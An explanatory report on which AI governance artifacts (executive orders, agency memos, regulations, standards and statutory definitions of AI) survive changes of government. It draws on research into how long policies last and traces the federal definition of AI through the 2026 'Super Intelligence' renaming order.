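# Which AI governance artifacts outlast changes of government, and why

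## What counts as a governance artifact, and what does it take to undo one?

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, public institutions and company promises through which governments steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Since 2019, most US federal AI policy has rested on presidential orders and agency documents, with few statutes behind them, and the presidency has changed parties twice. Britain, Canada and South Korea have also changed leaders while their AI policies were still new. Some of what the outgoing governments left is still in force, but their successors revoked other parts or reissued them under new titles.

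A governance artifact is any product of AI policy-making that can stay in force or in use after the officials who wrote it have left. Seven kinds appear repeatedly.

| Kind | AI example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition | The definition of AI in Title 15 of the US Code | Statute |
| Technical standard | The AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 2023 | The issuing body's authority |
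| Compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which a duty applies) | The line of 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 order on AI | Executive order |
| Agency guidance | The 2024 memo on agencies' own use of AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office | Memo, backed by a statute |
| Institution | The US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | A decision of the Commerce Department |
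| Voluntary commitment | Safety promises that sixteen AI companies made to the Biden White House | The companies' word |
| Binding law | The EU's AI Act, 2024 | Legislation |

The same kind of artifact, such as a compute threshold, may be set by an executive order, a state statute or an EU regulation, and a government that wants to remove it faces a different task in each case. FAS's *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* quotes Congressional Research Service analysts, who said when Donald Trump first succeeded Barack Obama that the ease of changing an inherited policy depends on whether it came from an executive order, an agency policy statement or an agency rule.

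### How each legal form comes undone

An executive order is a president's written directive to federal agencies. It has legal effect only if it draws on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). Under a procedure President Kennedy set out in 1962, a draft goes to the Office of Management and Budget and then to the attorney general before the president signs it, but a president faces no penalty for skipping these steps. A successor can revoke the order by signing another one. Congress can prevent this by codifying the order, which means writing its content into statute. Congress can also nullify an order that rests on delegated power.

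Without codification, a policy can be reversed repeatedly for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example. In April 1992, President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not oblige them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the policy in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed the policy again in January 2009.

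The budget director can undo an OMB memo, which tells agencies how to carry out a policy, by issuing a replacement. In April 2025, the director did this with one sentence in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which "rescinds and replaces" the Biden-era memo on agencies' use of AI. However, a footnote in the new memo cites the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required OMB to issue a memo of this kind. The director could therefore change most of the contents at will, but could not lawfully rescind the memo without replacing it.

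A final regulation is much harder to remove. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must publish a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, take public comments, answer the significant ones and publish a final rule, which generally cannot take effect for at least 30 days. To repeal the rule, the agency must repeat this process. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that courts then expect the agency to say why it changed its mind, give good reasons for the new policy, address earlier factual findings that weigh against it, and consider people and firms that have relied on the old rule.

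An agency can generally withdraw a final rule without asking for comments if the Federal Register has not yet printed it. Once the rule is in print, courts have usually treated even a delay of its effective date as an amendment that needs the full rulemaking procedure. Recent administrations have therefore begun with a freeze on whatever their predecessors left unfinished.

The procedure also has exceptions, and the second Trump administration has used them widely. An agency may skip public comment for "good cause", which courts have read as essentially an emergency power, and for rules on matters such as grants, foreign affairs or internal procedure. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a Union of Concerned Scientists count in which about 31% of the final rules issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025 were made without notice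 and comment. Some of those omissions may well have been lawful and routine, so the share does not measure abuse. In 2026 a federal district court struck down parts of a rule on immigration appeals because the Justice Department had applied the exceptions too broadly, and the government appealed. But courts act after the fact, and as Hart-Curran and Kranz point out, a repeal that takes effect at once can change what companies do even if a judge later finds it unlawful. Their examples come mostly from environmental, civil rights and immigration law, but the same act governs AI regulations.

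Congress has its own shortcut for undoing agency rules, the Congressional Review Act of 1996. A simple majority in both houses and the president's signature nullify a rule immediately, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* (2025) explains, and a lookback window lets a new Congress reach rules from the last months of the old one. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, counts one use before 2017, 16 in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. Each of the last three rounds followed a change of party in the White House. The act also bars the agency from reissuing a rule "in substantially the same form", so a rule that Congress has nullified is harder to bring back than one that an agency has repealed.

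Repealing a statute requires a new statute, which must pass both houses of Congress and either be signed by the president or get enough votes to override a veto. In the Senate, it usually also needs 60 votes to end debate. The definition of AI in Title 15 of the US Code, published on the government's publishing site, GovInfo, has this protection. A president who dislikes a statute can still enforce it weakly or ask Congress to cut its funding, but neither changes its text.

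The body that issues a voluntary standard can revise or withdraw it. NIST can do this to its own framework without notice and comment because the framework is not binding. Since NIST is part of the Commerce Department, a president can also order a revision through the secretary, but has no such authority over international standards bodies. Institutions and company commitments have the least legal protection. A secretary who set up an office by departmental decision can close it the same way, and a company can stop honoring a promise.

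In a parliamentary system such as Britain's or Canada's, the government normally has a majority in the elected chamber, so a new prime minister can repeal a statute far more easily than a US president can. Ministers can also change many detailed regulations using powers granted by existing acts. Bills that have not passed usually lapse when a parliamentary session ends or an election is called. South Korea's directly elected president needs the National Assembly to change a statute. No single election replaces all of the EU's lawmakers. The European Commission proposes an amendment or repeal, and both the European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, must agree to it. Elections in one country therefore change EU law slowly, if at all.

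### Five outcomes

A new government can do five things with an artifact it inherits. The first is to keep it, which means the artifact stays in force under its own name. Biden, for example, kept Trump's December 2020 order on agencies' use of AI, and OMB was still citing it in April 2025.

An artifact is renamed if its substance continues under a different label. One clear example occurred without a change of government. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The White House presents the order as replacing the old term (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). An executive order cannot amend the US Code, so Congress's wording remains there.

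An artifact is rewritten if a new text takes over its job, as happened with the OMB memo, and revoked if it loses force and nothing immediately replaces it. It is revived if its content returns after a gap. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to certain frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, for up to 30 days before wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked seventeen months earlier. The revival is partial, and the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that the section on the voluntary arrangement should not be read as authorizing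 mandatory licensing or preclearance. A policy can thus be revoked and later revived, so its outcome depends partly on when it is assessed.

### Survival in text and survival in function

All five outcomes describe what happens to a document, but not whether the work it was meant to do still gets done, so we need two measures of survival. An artifact survives in text if it is formally in force, under its old name or a new one. It survives in function if it still does the work officials made it to do.

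A governance document can exist without achieving its aim, and the practices it requires can continue after it is gone. In his first week in office, Obama signed an order that his administration presented as the first step toward closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. The facility was still open in July 2024, when the Congressional Research Service cited the order as one that was not enough to achieve its aim. Biden's OMB memo has been replaced, but the new memo preserved the chief AI officers in each agency and most of the safeguards for consequential uses, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). A count of surviving documents would record the Biden memo as a loss, even though what agencies had to do stayed mostly the same.

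Political scientists describe two ways a surviving text can lose its original function, drift and conversion. In drift, the world changes while the text stays the same, as when a compute threshold no longer picks out the models that worried its drafters. In conversion, officials keep an institution or rule but use it for another purpose. Function is harder to establish than legal status. A researcher can check the Federal Register to see whether an order is in force, but evidence about function has to come from budgets, staffing, compliance and enforcement, and reasonable people will sometimes interpret it differently.

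### The changes of government

Five handovers serve as tests.

- United States, January 2021: Joe Biden, a Democrat, succeeded Donald Trump, a Republican. Biden reversed major Trump policies by executive order on his first day, but left the main AI orders alone.
- United Kingdom, July 2024: Labour under Keir Starmer defeated the Conservatives, who had governed for fourteen years.
- United States, January 2025: Trump returned to office.
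- Canada, March 2025: Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister and won an election the next month. Both are Liberals, which makes this a milder test.
- South Korea, June 2025: Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidency after the Constitutional Court had removed the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol.

The January 2025 change of government in the United States is the most informative, because the country already had at least one artifact of almost every kind and the incoming president had campaigned on repealing the most prominent one.

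### January 2025: one order and its products

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to 36 pages and covers matters from weapons risks to workers' rights. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 with one line, item (ggg) in a long list that the Federal Register (2025) printed eight days later. The list revoked 78 Biden orders and memoranda, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Three of them were orders Biden had used to revoke earlier presidents' directives.

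That line ended the order but left in place what agencies had produced under it. The same document required two White House policy directors to review everything agencies had done under any of the revoked orders. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which deals with AI alone. It required three presidential advisers to begin immediately reviewing all actions taken under Order 14110 and to identify any that stood in the way of American "AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Agency heads were then to "suspend, revise, or rescind" those actions as the law allowed, and to grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. The legal limit matters because a presidential order does not excuse an agency from the procedure for repealing a regulation. OMB had 60 days to revise its two AI memos. Trump's order also used the same US Code definition of AI as Biden's.

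According to CFR's *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, published the day after the second order, agencies had essentially finished the tasks Biden set them, so the repeal itself had little substantive impact. The new administration could keep the useful products and remove the burdensome parts, start over, or repeal without replacement and let each agency decide its own approach.

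Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, published a more detailed forecast. In *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, Robusto sorted the order's products into standalone projects, guidelines, programs and regulations. He expected the standalone projects to survive unless the new administration had a specific objection, because they had already been released. His examples were a supplement on generative AI to NIST's risk framework and a set of Energy Department tools for processing permits. He thought the other three groups were more vulnerable. The guidelines included the OMB memo, which used the kind of language about "rights-impacting" AI that the new administration wanted to drop. The programs included a pilot, due to run until January 2026, that gave researchers computing power and data. Robusto thought it might finish its existing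 projects but take on no new ones.

Final regulations are the hardest executive product to undo, yet the two rules Robusto discusses in his regulations group, a reporting duty for developers of frontier models and one for cloud providers with foreign customers, were among the easiest to stop. The Commerce Department had proposed both in 2024 and finalized neither, so Trump's general freeze on rulemaking was enough to halt them. Robusto's grouping therefore shows that protection depends on whether the work was complete, as well as on its legal form. Completion offers only limited protection, since an agency can withdraw a finished guide without any procedure, but the guide stays in place until someone decides to withdraw it.

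Two items are hard to classify. The first is the AI Safety Institute, which many people associated with Order 14110. The Commerce Department had created it under older powers and announced it a day after Biden signed the order, so the repeal left it in place, though Robusto expected the new administration to at least rename it. The second is a group of regulations that were already final and drew partly on the order, including a framework for exports of AI chips and a health department rule on the transparency of algorithms. In January 2025, lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, writing in National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*, could not say whether the revocation affected these regulations. Under ordinary rulemaking principles it did not, because a final regulation stays in force until the agency, Congress or a court removes it.

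Order 14110 had also amended a 2015 order in which Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. In March 2025 Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House that he had revoked Biden's order and that the emergency remained in effect. The letter is printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

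## How long do government policies last outside AI?

AI policy is too young to show how often governments undo what they inherit, but researchers have measured how long executive orders, statutes, agencies and referendum measures last in older policy areas. Nearly all of this work tracks whether legal texts survive, and only a little of it examines whether the policies still function.

### Executive orders

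The standard study of how long executive orders last is *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, by the political scientist Sharece Thrower (2017). It applies survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to orders from 1937 to 2013. For each year that an order has been in force, the model estimates its hazard, the risk that a president will revoke it that year given that it has lasted so far. The model also shows which traits of the order and which political conditions go with a higher or lower hazard.

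Some of Thrower's predictors are fixed once the president signs, such as the legal authority behind the order, while others change from year to year, such as which party holds the White House. Anonymous study notes on the article, Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, give some effect sizes. Orders issued under divided government, when the opposing party controls at least one house of Congress, had a 20% lower hazard of revocation. The hazard was 30% lower for orders that drew on a recent statute and 24% lower for orders on foreign policy. Presidents also revoked more of the orders they had inherited from the other party, and fewer orders overall in election years. The percentages are relative, so if presidents would otherwise revoke five of every hundred orders in a given year, a 20% lower hazard means they revoke four.

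Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* argues that executive orders issued during conflict between the branches last longer because they are of higher quality and have wider consensus behind them. A president who expects Congress to retaliate has reason to write a more moderate order, which gives the next president less to object to.

The percentages make that finding look more secure than it is. In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky rebuilt the dataset and found that it credited 65 revocations to the wrong president, mostly because handovers happen partway through a year. Correcting these errors changed the results little, but the main political effects could be positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero depending on the control variables used. The most consistent result was that presidents revoke more orders from predecessors they disagree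 with.

Executive Order 12553, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1986, also distorts the data. It revoked more than 360 earlier orders, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. The White House called the revoked orders obsolete or inactive, and most had long since served their purpose. A survival model counts them as more than 360 separate decisions in one year, so the political conditions of 1986 look like causes of revocation. When Thrower left Reagan's order out, her main effects weakened. The order also raises the overall revocation rate from about 19% to about 25%, or roughly 1,600 of some 6,500 orders.

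Either way, presidents have revoked at most a quarter of the orders signed since 1937, but they have changed many of the others. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on the limits to presidential power, reports that presidents later altered half of the orders issued from 1949 to 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group. Fewer than 1% of the amendments essentially rewrote the order.

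A president may also leave an order alone because revoking it would achieve little. Lowande and Poznansky identified orders that release, move or set aside government property or personnel, such as orders to sell land, declassify records or deploy troops. A successor can repeal such an order but cannot easily reverse its effects. About 41% of orders were of this kind, and presidents later revoked 21% of them, compared with 30% of the rest.

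The same authors then looked only at the presidential term after each order, which excludes most of the later revocations that simply clear out old orders. The average chance of revocation in that term was 11%. It rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president came from the opposing party, and by about 3 points if the order was issued under unified government. The second figure, reached in a different way, supports Thrower's finding about conflict between the branches. For orders with hard-to-reverse outcomes, they could not tell whether a change of party affected the chance of revocation.

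Their example of a repeal without consequences is Barack Obama's 2015 order that police departments return tracked armored vehicles, grenade launchers and some other surplus equipment from the Defense Department. The department scrapped much of what came back, and the National Guard in Michigan blew up old vehicles during target practice. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the supply of such equipment to the police did not increase, so Obama's policy kept most of its effect.

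Such orders made up a majority of all orders until the early 1950s but have made up only about a fifth since Reagan. Most modern orders start a policy process or tell agencies how to manage their work, and a successor can stop either fairly easily.

### Statutes, programs and agencies

Congress changes statutes more often than their reputation for permanence suggests. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found that Congress frequently restructures and ends federal programs, and that funding for the survivors varies substantially. They argue that a program is most at risk when the partisan makeup of the sitting Congress differs sharply from that of the Congress that created it.

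Conflict at the time of enactment seems to have the opposite effect on statutes from the one Thrower found for orders. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied how soon Congress amends significant laws and found that those written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. They explain this by arguing that a unified coalition can protect what it wants from later change.

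The two results may be compatible. Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments, including ones that strengthened a law, while Thrower counted revocations. Laws also require more bargaining than executive orders. Members of Congress who disagree may settle on a text that none of them much likes and return to it later, whereas a president facing a hostile Congress still writes the order alone and can make it coherent. Neither explanation has been tested directly, so bipartisan origin is a weak basis for predicting that a policy will last.

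*Political Learning from Rare Events* (*Political Analysis*, 2004) followed US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. It found that, in the first fifty years of an agency's life, the risk of termination was highest about five years after its creation. An agency that survives a change of government at age two may therefore still face its highest risk. Termination was also less likely under divided government and, more surprisingly, when deficits were high.

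### Close referendums

The decision to adopt a policy may have little effect on whether it is in force fifty years later, because a later legislature might have adopted it anyway. To measure that effect, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the decision. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff did this for more than 800 state policies put to close referendums in the United States since 1900, in a 2023 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*.

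Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, comparing referendums that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass, which is usually 50%. Small chance differences in turnout could have reversed a win with 50.5% of the vote or a loss with 49.5%, so close winners and close losers should be alike on average, except that the winners became law. If the share of policies operating decades later jumps suddenly at the threshold, the vote caused the jump.

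Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was operating 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed within the first few years or decades, and the gap then stayed fairly stable. Local votes on land conservation show the same early catch-up. Municipalities where such a measure narrowly failed later passed about 0.28 more such measures than municipalities where it narrowly succeeded.

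Freitas-Groff attributes this persistence to fading attention. A referendum takes place when interest in a subject is unusually high. Afterward interest falls, and few people work to repeal a policy that passed or revive one that failed. Consistent with this, policies that attracted more news coverage before the election cycle, or that directly affected more people, persisted moderately less. Importance alone did not predict persistence, whether Freitas-Groff measured it by his own rating or by official projections of the fiscal effect.

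Smaller samples of congressional legislation and of referendums in other countries showed a similar pattern. Policies seemed to persist less where politicians could settle on a milder version, as with taxes. Proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form.

### Why policies persist

Repealing a policy is hard partly because of legal requirements, such as the procedure for undoing a regulation, and partly because it takes time and staff. Even for an executive order, the White House usually has to negotiate with the agencies that carry it out. Courts can also block a repeal. In 2020 the Supreme Court stopped Trump from ending Obama's program for immigrants who had arrived as children, because officials had not properly considered how people had come to rely on it. The program rested only on a departmental memo, so even a policy with a weak legal basis can gain some protection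 once people organize their lives around it.

People who benefit from a policy may also defend it, which political scientists call policy feedback. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) give the example of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans. It gave recipients a deep sense of entitlement and kept consistent support in Congress, even as its costs strained the budget. Companies can also defend a rule once they have invested in complying with it. Freitas-Groff, however, found no evidence that the policies in his sample created their own support over time. Medicare pays large benefits to tens of millions of voters, and most policies have no comparable constituency.

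A president's order can survive without defenders if it gets little attention, because presidents have limited time and gain little credit for repealing an obscure order. It loses this protection once it attracts attention. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson signed an order requiring federal contractors to take affirmative action against discrimination. Later presidents of both parties kept it in force for nearly sixty years, until Trump revoked it in January 2025 as part of a campaign against diversity programs.

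Successors also keep policies that are useful to them. In *Why Revoking Trump's Executive Orders Isn't Enough To Undo Their Effects*, a news article on Biden's first repeals, Thrower said, "If something gives presidents power, they'd generally like to hold on to it." White House review of major regulations is an example. Reagan set up the modern system in 1981 and opponents of deregulation disliked it, but in 1993 Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order with one that kept the central review. Presidents of both parties have used Clinton's version since then, and Trump extended it to independent agencies in 2025.

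The federal minimum wage is a standard example of drift. Congress last raised it in 2009, to $7.25 an hour, and by 2025 inflation had removed about a third of its purchasing power without opponents of a higher wage having to repeal anything. The US Digital Service, which Obama created in 2014 to improve government websites and software, is an example of conversion. On his first day back in office, Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service and made it the base for a campaign to cut spending and staff. A successor can get a working office with a budget and legal authority more quickly by taking over an existing one.

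### A technical number that did not last

The social cost of carbon, a technical number buried in agency documents, is the clearest counterexample to the idea that low attention protects policies. It is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage that one additional metric ton of carbon dioxide does over the following centuries, including harm to health, crops and property. Agencies use it to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations, multiplying the tons a rule would avoid by the dollar figure and counting the product as a benefit.

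A federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that the government could not treat the benefit of lower carbon emissions as zero when it set fuel economy standards. In 2009, Obama's administration convened a group from several agencies to produce a common figure for that benefit. All the central estimates in the table are for a ton emitted in 2020.

| Administration | Year of estimate | Value per metric ton | Basis |
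|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 2010 | $26 | Worldwide damage, 3% discount rate |
| Obama | 2016 | $42 | Same choices, updated models |
| Trump, first term | 2017 onward | About $1 to $7 | Damage within the United States, discount rates of 7% and 3% |
| Biden | 2021 | $51 | Obama's 2016 estimate, adjusted for inflation |
| Biden | 2023 | $190 | New models from the Environmental Protection Agency, 2% discount rate |
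| Trump, second term | 2025 | None for general use | Agencies to omit the figure unless a statute plainly requires it |

The Obama figures are in 2007 dollars and the Biden figures in 2020 dollars, so the rise from $42 to $51 is only inflation. The other changes come largely from whether each administration counted damage outside the United States and which discount rate it used. The discount rate sets how much less a harm counts for each year it lies in the future. A dollar of damage a century from now counts as about 14 cents at 2%, 5 cents at 3% and a tenth of a cent at 7%. Economists disagree about the right rate, partly for ethical reasons, so each administration could defend its choice as a technical judgment.

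The value chosen for the social cost of carbon decided whether major regulations appeared worth their cost. For a rule that avoids 100 million tons of emissions, the climate benefit is $700 million at $7 a ton, $5.1 billion at $51 and $19 billion at $190. Power companies, oil-producing states and environmental groups all understood this, so the number never became obscure. It was also easy to change. Trump disbanded the interagency group responsible for it by executive order in March 2017, Biden restored the group on his first day in office, and Trump disbanded it again on the first day of his second term.

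Parts of the method outlasted the figure. In Trump's first term, agencies ran the same three computer models that Obama's group had used, but with different inputs. Freitas-Groff found that importance alone does not make a policy short-lived, so the figure was probably short-lived because a great deal depended on it and, in addition, organized groups were watching it and a president could reset it without Congress or a full rulemaking.

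### How far the findings carry over to AI

The averages for executive orders cover very different documents, from pay scales and land reservations to civil rights policy. Orders on AI mostly direct agencies to write guidance or set up working groups, and Lowande and Poznansky classify tasks of that kind as easy to reverse. The 30% revocation rate for such orders is therefore a better starting point for AI orders than the overall 25%. But the 30% rate includes orders that are decades old and have had more time to be revoked, while the oldest US order devoted to AI dates from 2019.

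It is hard to compare how long statutes, orders and standards last because politicians do not choose among them at random. A president who lacks the votes for a bill signs an order instead, so contentious policies tend to end up as orders, which are the easiest form to revoke. If orders disappear more often than statutes, some of the difference comes from how contentious the policies were. Studies of close referendums avoid this problem, but their results apply only to measures that divided voters almost evenly, and few AI standards or definitions have been put to a vote.

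Polarization has also changed since most of these data were collected. According to *Between Two Fires*, in their first years in office George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. On his first day back, Trump revoked 78 Biden directives. That figure includes memoranda, which the earlier counts leave out, but this difference is far too small to explain the increase. Good Morning America reported that Trump had already doubled Biden's record for revocations, and linked such repeals to orders that reflect polarizing or unpopular partisan priorities. Presidents are also signing more orders that a successor may want to remove. Trump issued 217 in the first ten months of his second term, compared with an average of 46 a year over the previous five decades. A model fitted to data that end in 2013 will probably underestimate the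 risk that an order with a clear partisan label will be revoked.

The referendum results have a different weakness as a guide to AI. Policies in that sample lasted because people stopped thinking about them after the vote, and those that drew more interest were less likely to last. AI becomes more prominent each year, so people may never stop thinking about the rules that govern it.

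## Did the legal definition of AI survive?

The federal definition of AI drew little political attention for nearly six years, and its wording hasn't changed since Congress enacted it. It comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a law on coordinating federal AI research, which Congress attached to the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI, including its plan to rename military bases, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. Trump's orders now rely on this definition.

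Section 9401(3) of Title 15, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter, defines AI as a machine-based system that works toward "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual environments. Under the definition, AI systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into a model through automated analysis, and use the model to formulate options for information or action. An email spam filter fits this description because it reads incoming messages and uses a model built from earlier mail to decide which ones to block.

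The 2024 edition of the U.S. Code prints Biden's Executive Order 14110 in full as a note beneath this section. A copy of the section, *Definitions*, saved in August 2026 no longer includes the order but lists no amendments to the section itself.

### How the wording has aged

Congress took its wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that adopted a definition of an AI system in May 2019. The first sentence of the US text matches the OECD's almost word for word, and the second adapts a longer description by the OECD's expert group. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the EU's AI Act closely follows the revised version.

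| | US Code, 2021 | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" | "Explicit or implicit" |
| Outputs named | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same three | Adds content | Adds content |
| How the system works | Perceives, builds a model by automated analysis, uses it to form options | Not in the definition | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Infers from its input how to generate outputs |
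| Autonomy | Not mentioned | Varying levels | Varies between systems | Varying levels |
| Change after deployment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Varies between systems | Possible but not required |

The OECD dropped "human-defined" because a system can pursue objectives that nobody wrote down, such as those it learned from its training data. On a literal reading of the US text, a system that had acquired its own goals might no longer count as AI, even though that is when regulators would most want to cover it. A court would probably avoid that result by treating the engineers' training target or the user's instruction as the human-defined objective.

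The OECD added "content" to its definition to make clear that it covers programs that write text or produce images. A poem is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, although a language model produces it by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Biden's order avoided the problem by defining generative AI separately, as a class of AI models that produce "derived synthetic content", according to the Federal Register. That separate definition lapsed with the order, but federal agencies still treat chatbots as AI, so its loss has had little practical effect.

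The word "infers" matters most in the EU, where it separates AI from ordinary software. The act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The US text may draw the line slightly differently. The OECD's expert group had allowed for models that people build by hand, but Congress mentioned only automated analysis. A medical program that reasons from rules written by doctors could therefore meet the EU definition but not the American one.

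A company that breaks the EU act's prohibitions can owe up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, so European firms have good reason to contest the wording of the definition. In the United States, the definition in section 9401(3) mainly sets the scope of research programs and of instructions to agencies. Little money depends on whether a borderline case counts as AI, which helps explain why the US definition, unlike the social cost of carbon, has faced no serious effort to change it.

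Lawmakers writing new rules for companies have mostly preferred the newer wording. Colorado's 2024 AI law and California's 2025 law on frontier models both refer to explicit or implicit objectives and to inference from inputs. The federal text is still in force, but it is no longer the obvious model for new statutes.

All the definitions in the table describe what a system does rather than list the techniques behind it. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, which traces how definitions of AI influenced one another, quotes a Canadian government text that names techniques, from rules-based systems to neural networks. The European Commission's 2021 first draft of the AI Act also came with such a list, which lawmakers removed. A list needs updating whenever engineers adopt a new method. The US definition predates ChatGPT by almost two years and, on most readings, still covers it.

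### Incorporation by reference

A drafter can define AI by writing a new definition, copying an old one, or citing a section of another law. Lawyers call the last option incorporation by reference. It spares the drafter from renegotiating the wording and gives the new text a definition that Congress has already approved.

The main federal texts use all of these methods, and one order leaves AI undefined.

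| Text | Source of its definition of AI |
|---|---|
| Biden's Order 14110 (2023) | Points to 9401(3) and repeats its words |
| Treasury rule on US investment in Chinese technology (2024) | Its own text, with most of the same words |
| Trump's Order 14179, which replaced Biden's AI policy (2025) | Points to 9401(3) |
| Trump's Order 14277 on AI education (2025) | Points to 9401(3) |
| OMB's memo on agencies' use of AI (2025) | Points to a 2018 defense act with a different definition |
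| House bill to block state AI laws (2025), which the Senate rejected | Pointed to 9401(3) |
| Trump's Order 14409 on frontier models (2026) | None |
| Trump's Order 14434 on "Super Intelligence" (2026) | Points to 9401(3) |

The 2018 act, another annual defense bill, lists five alternative descriptions of AI, including systems designed to think or act like a human. The federal government thus has two statutory definitions, and its rules for agencies' own use of AI depend on the older one.

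Amending section 9401(3) would not necessarily change every text that cites it. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court described a long-standing presumption that a law citing a particular section of another statute adopts that section as it stood when the citing law was enacted, while a law referring to a general subject follows later changes in the law on that subject. Congress can override the presumption by making clear that it means the section as later amended.

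To change the definition throughout federal law, Congress would therefore have to amend section 9401(3), check each statute that cites it, and amend the 2018 definition separately. The president could update the orders by signing a new one, but the Treasury would need a new rulemaking. None of these steps is especially difficult, and Congress often makes such conforming amendments in a single bill. But someone has to find all the references and win votes for a change with little political reward.

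### The test of September 2026

In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Trump proposed a new name for AI, arguing that "artificial" made it sound fake. He then polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network, and "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on September 29.

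The order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents. It also bars the executive branch from acknowledging the old terms "in any applicable setting", but sets no date for the switch. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until someone amends them.

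Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines Super Intelligence as the technologies "encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in section 9401(3). AI developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, but the order's definition is broad enough to include a spam filter.

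A second part of the order could have more effect. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, to send Trump draft legislation defining Super Intelligence and to consider whether the new definition should replace the one in the statute. No draft seems to have been publicly reported by December 6, but Kratsios could have met the deadline privately, since the order only requires the draft to reach the president. Wiley Rein's lawyers expect any proposal to affect the National AI Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and the laws that authorize AI work at NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department.

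If Congress changed only the name, the scope of those laws would stay the same, but if it adopted the industry's meaning of superintelligence, programs written for AI in general might apply to very few systems, or none. Neither change seems close. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, wrote in early December that Congress would keep calling the technology AI, except perhaps for a frontier language model at or near superintelligence.

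California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded a day after Trump signed, with Executive Order N-10-26. Giella reports that it keeps state agencies using the term "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". NIST instead announced on its website that it was updating its communications to include the new term. NIST had little choice, because its parent department answers to the president.

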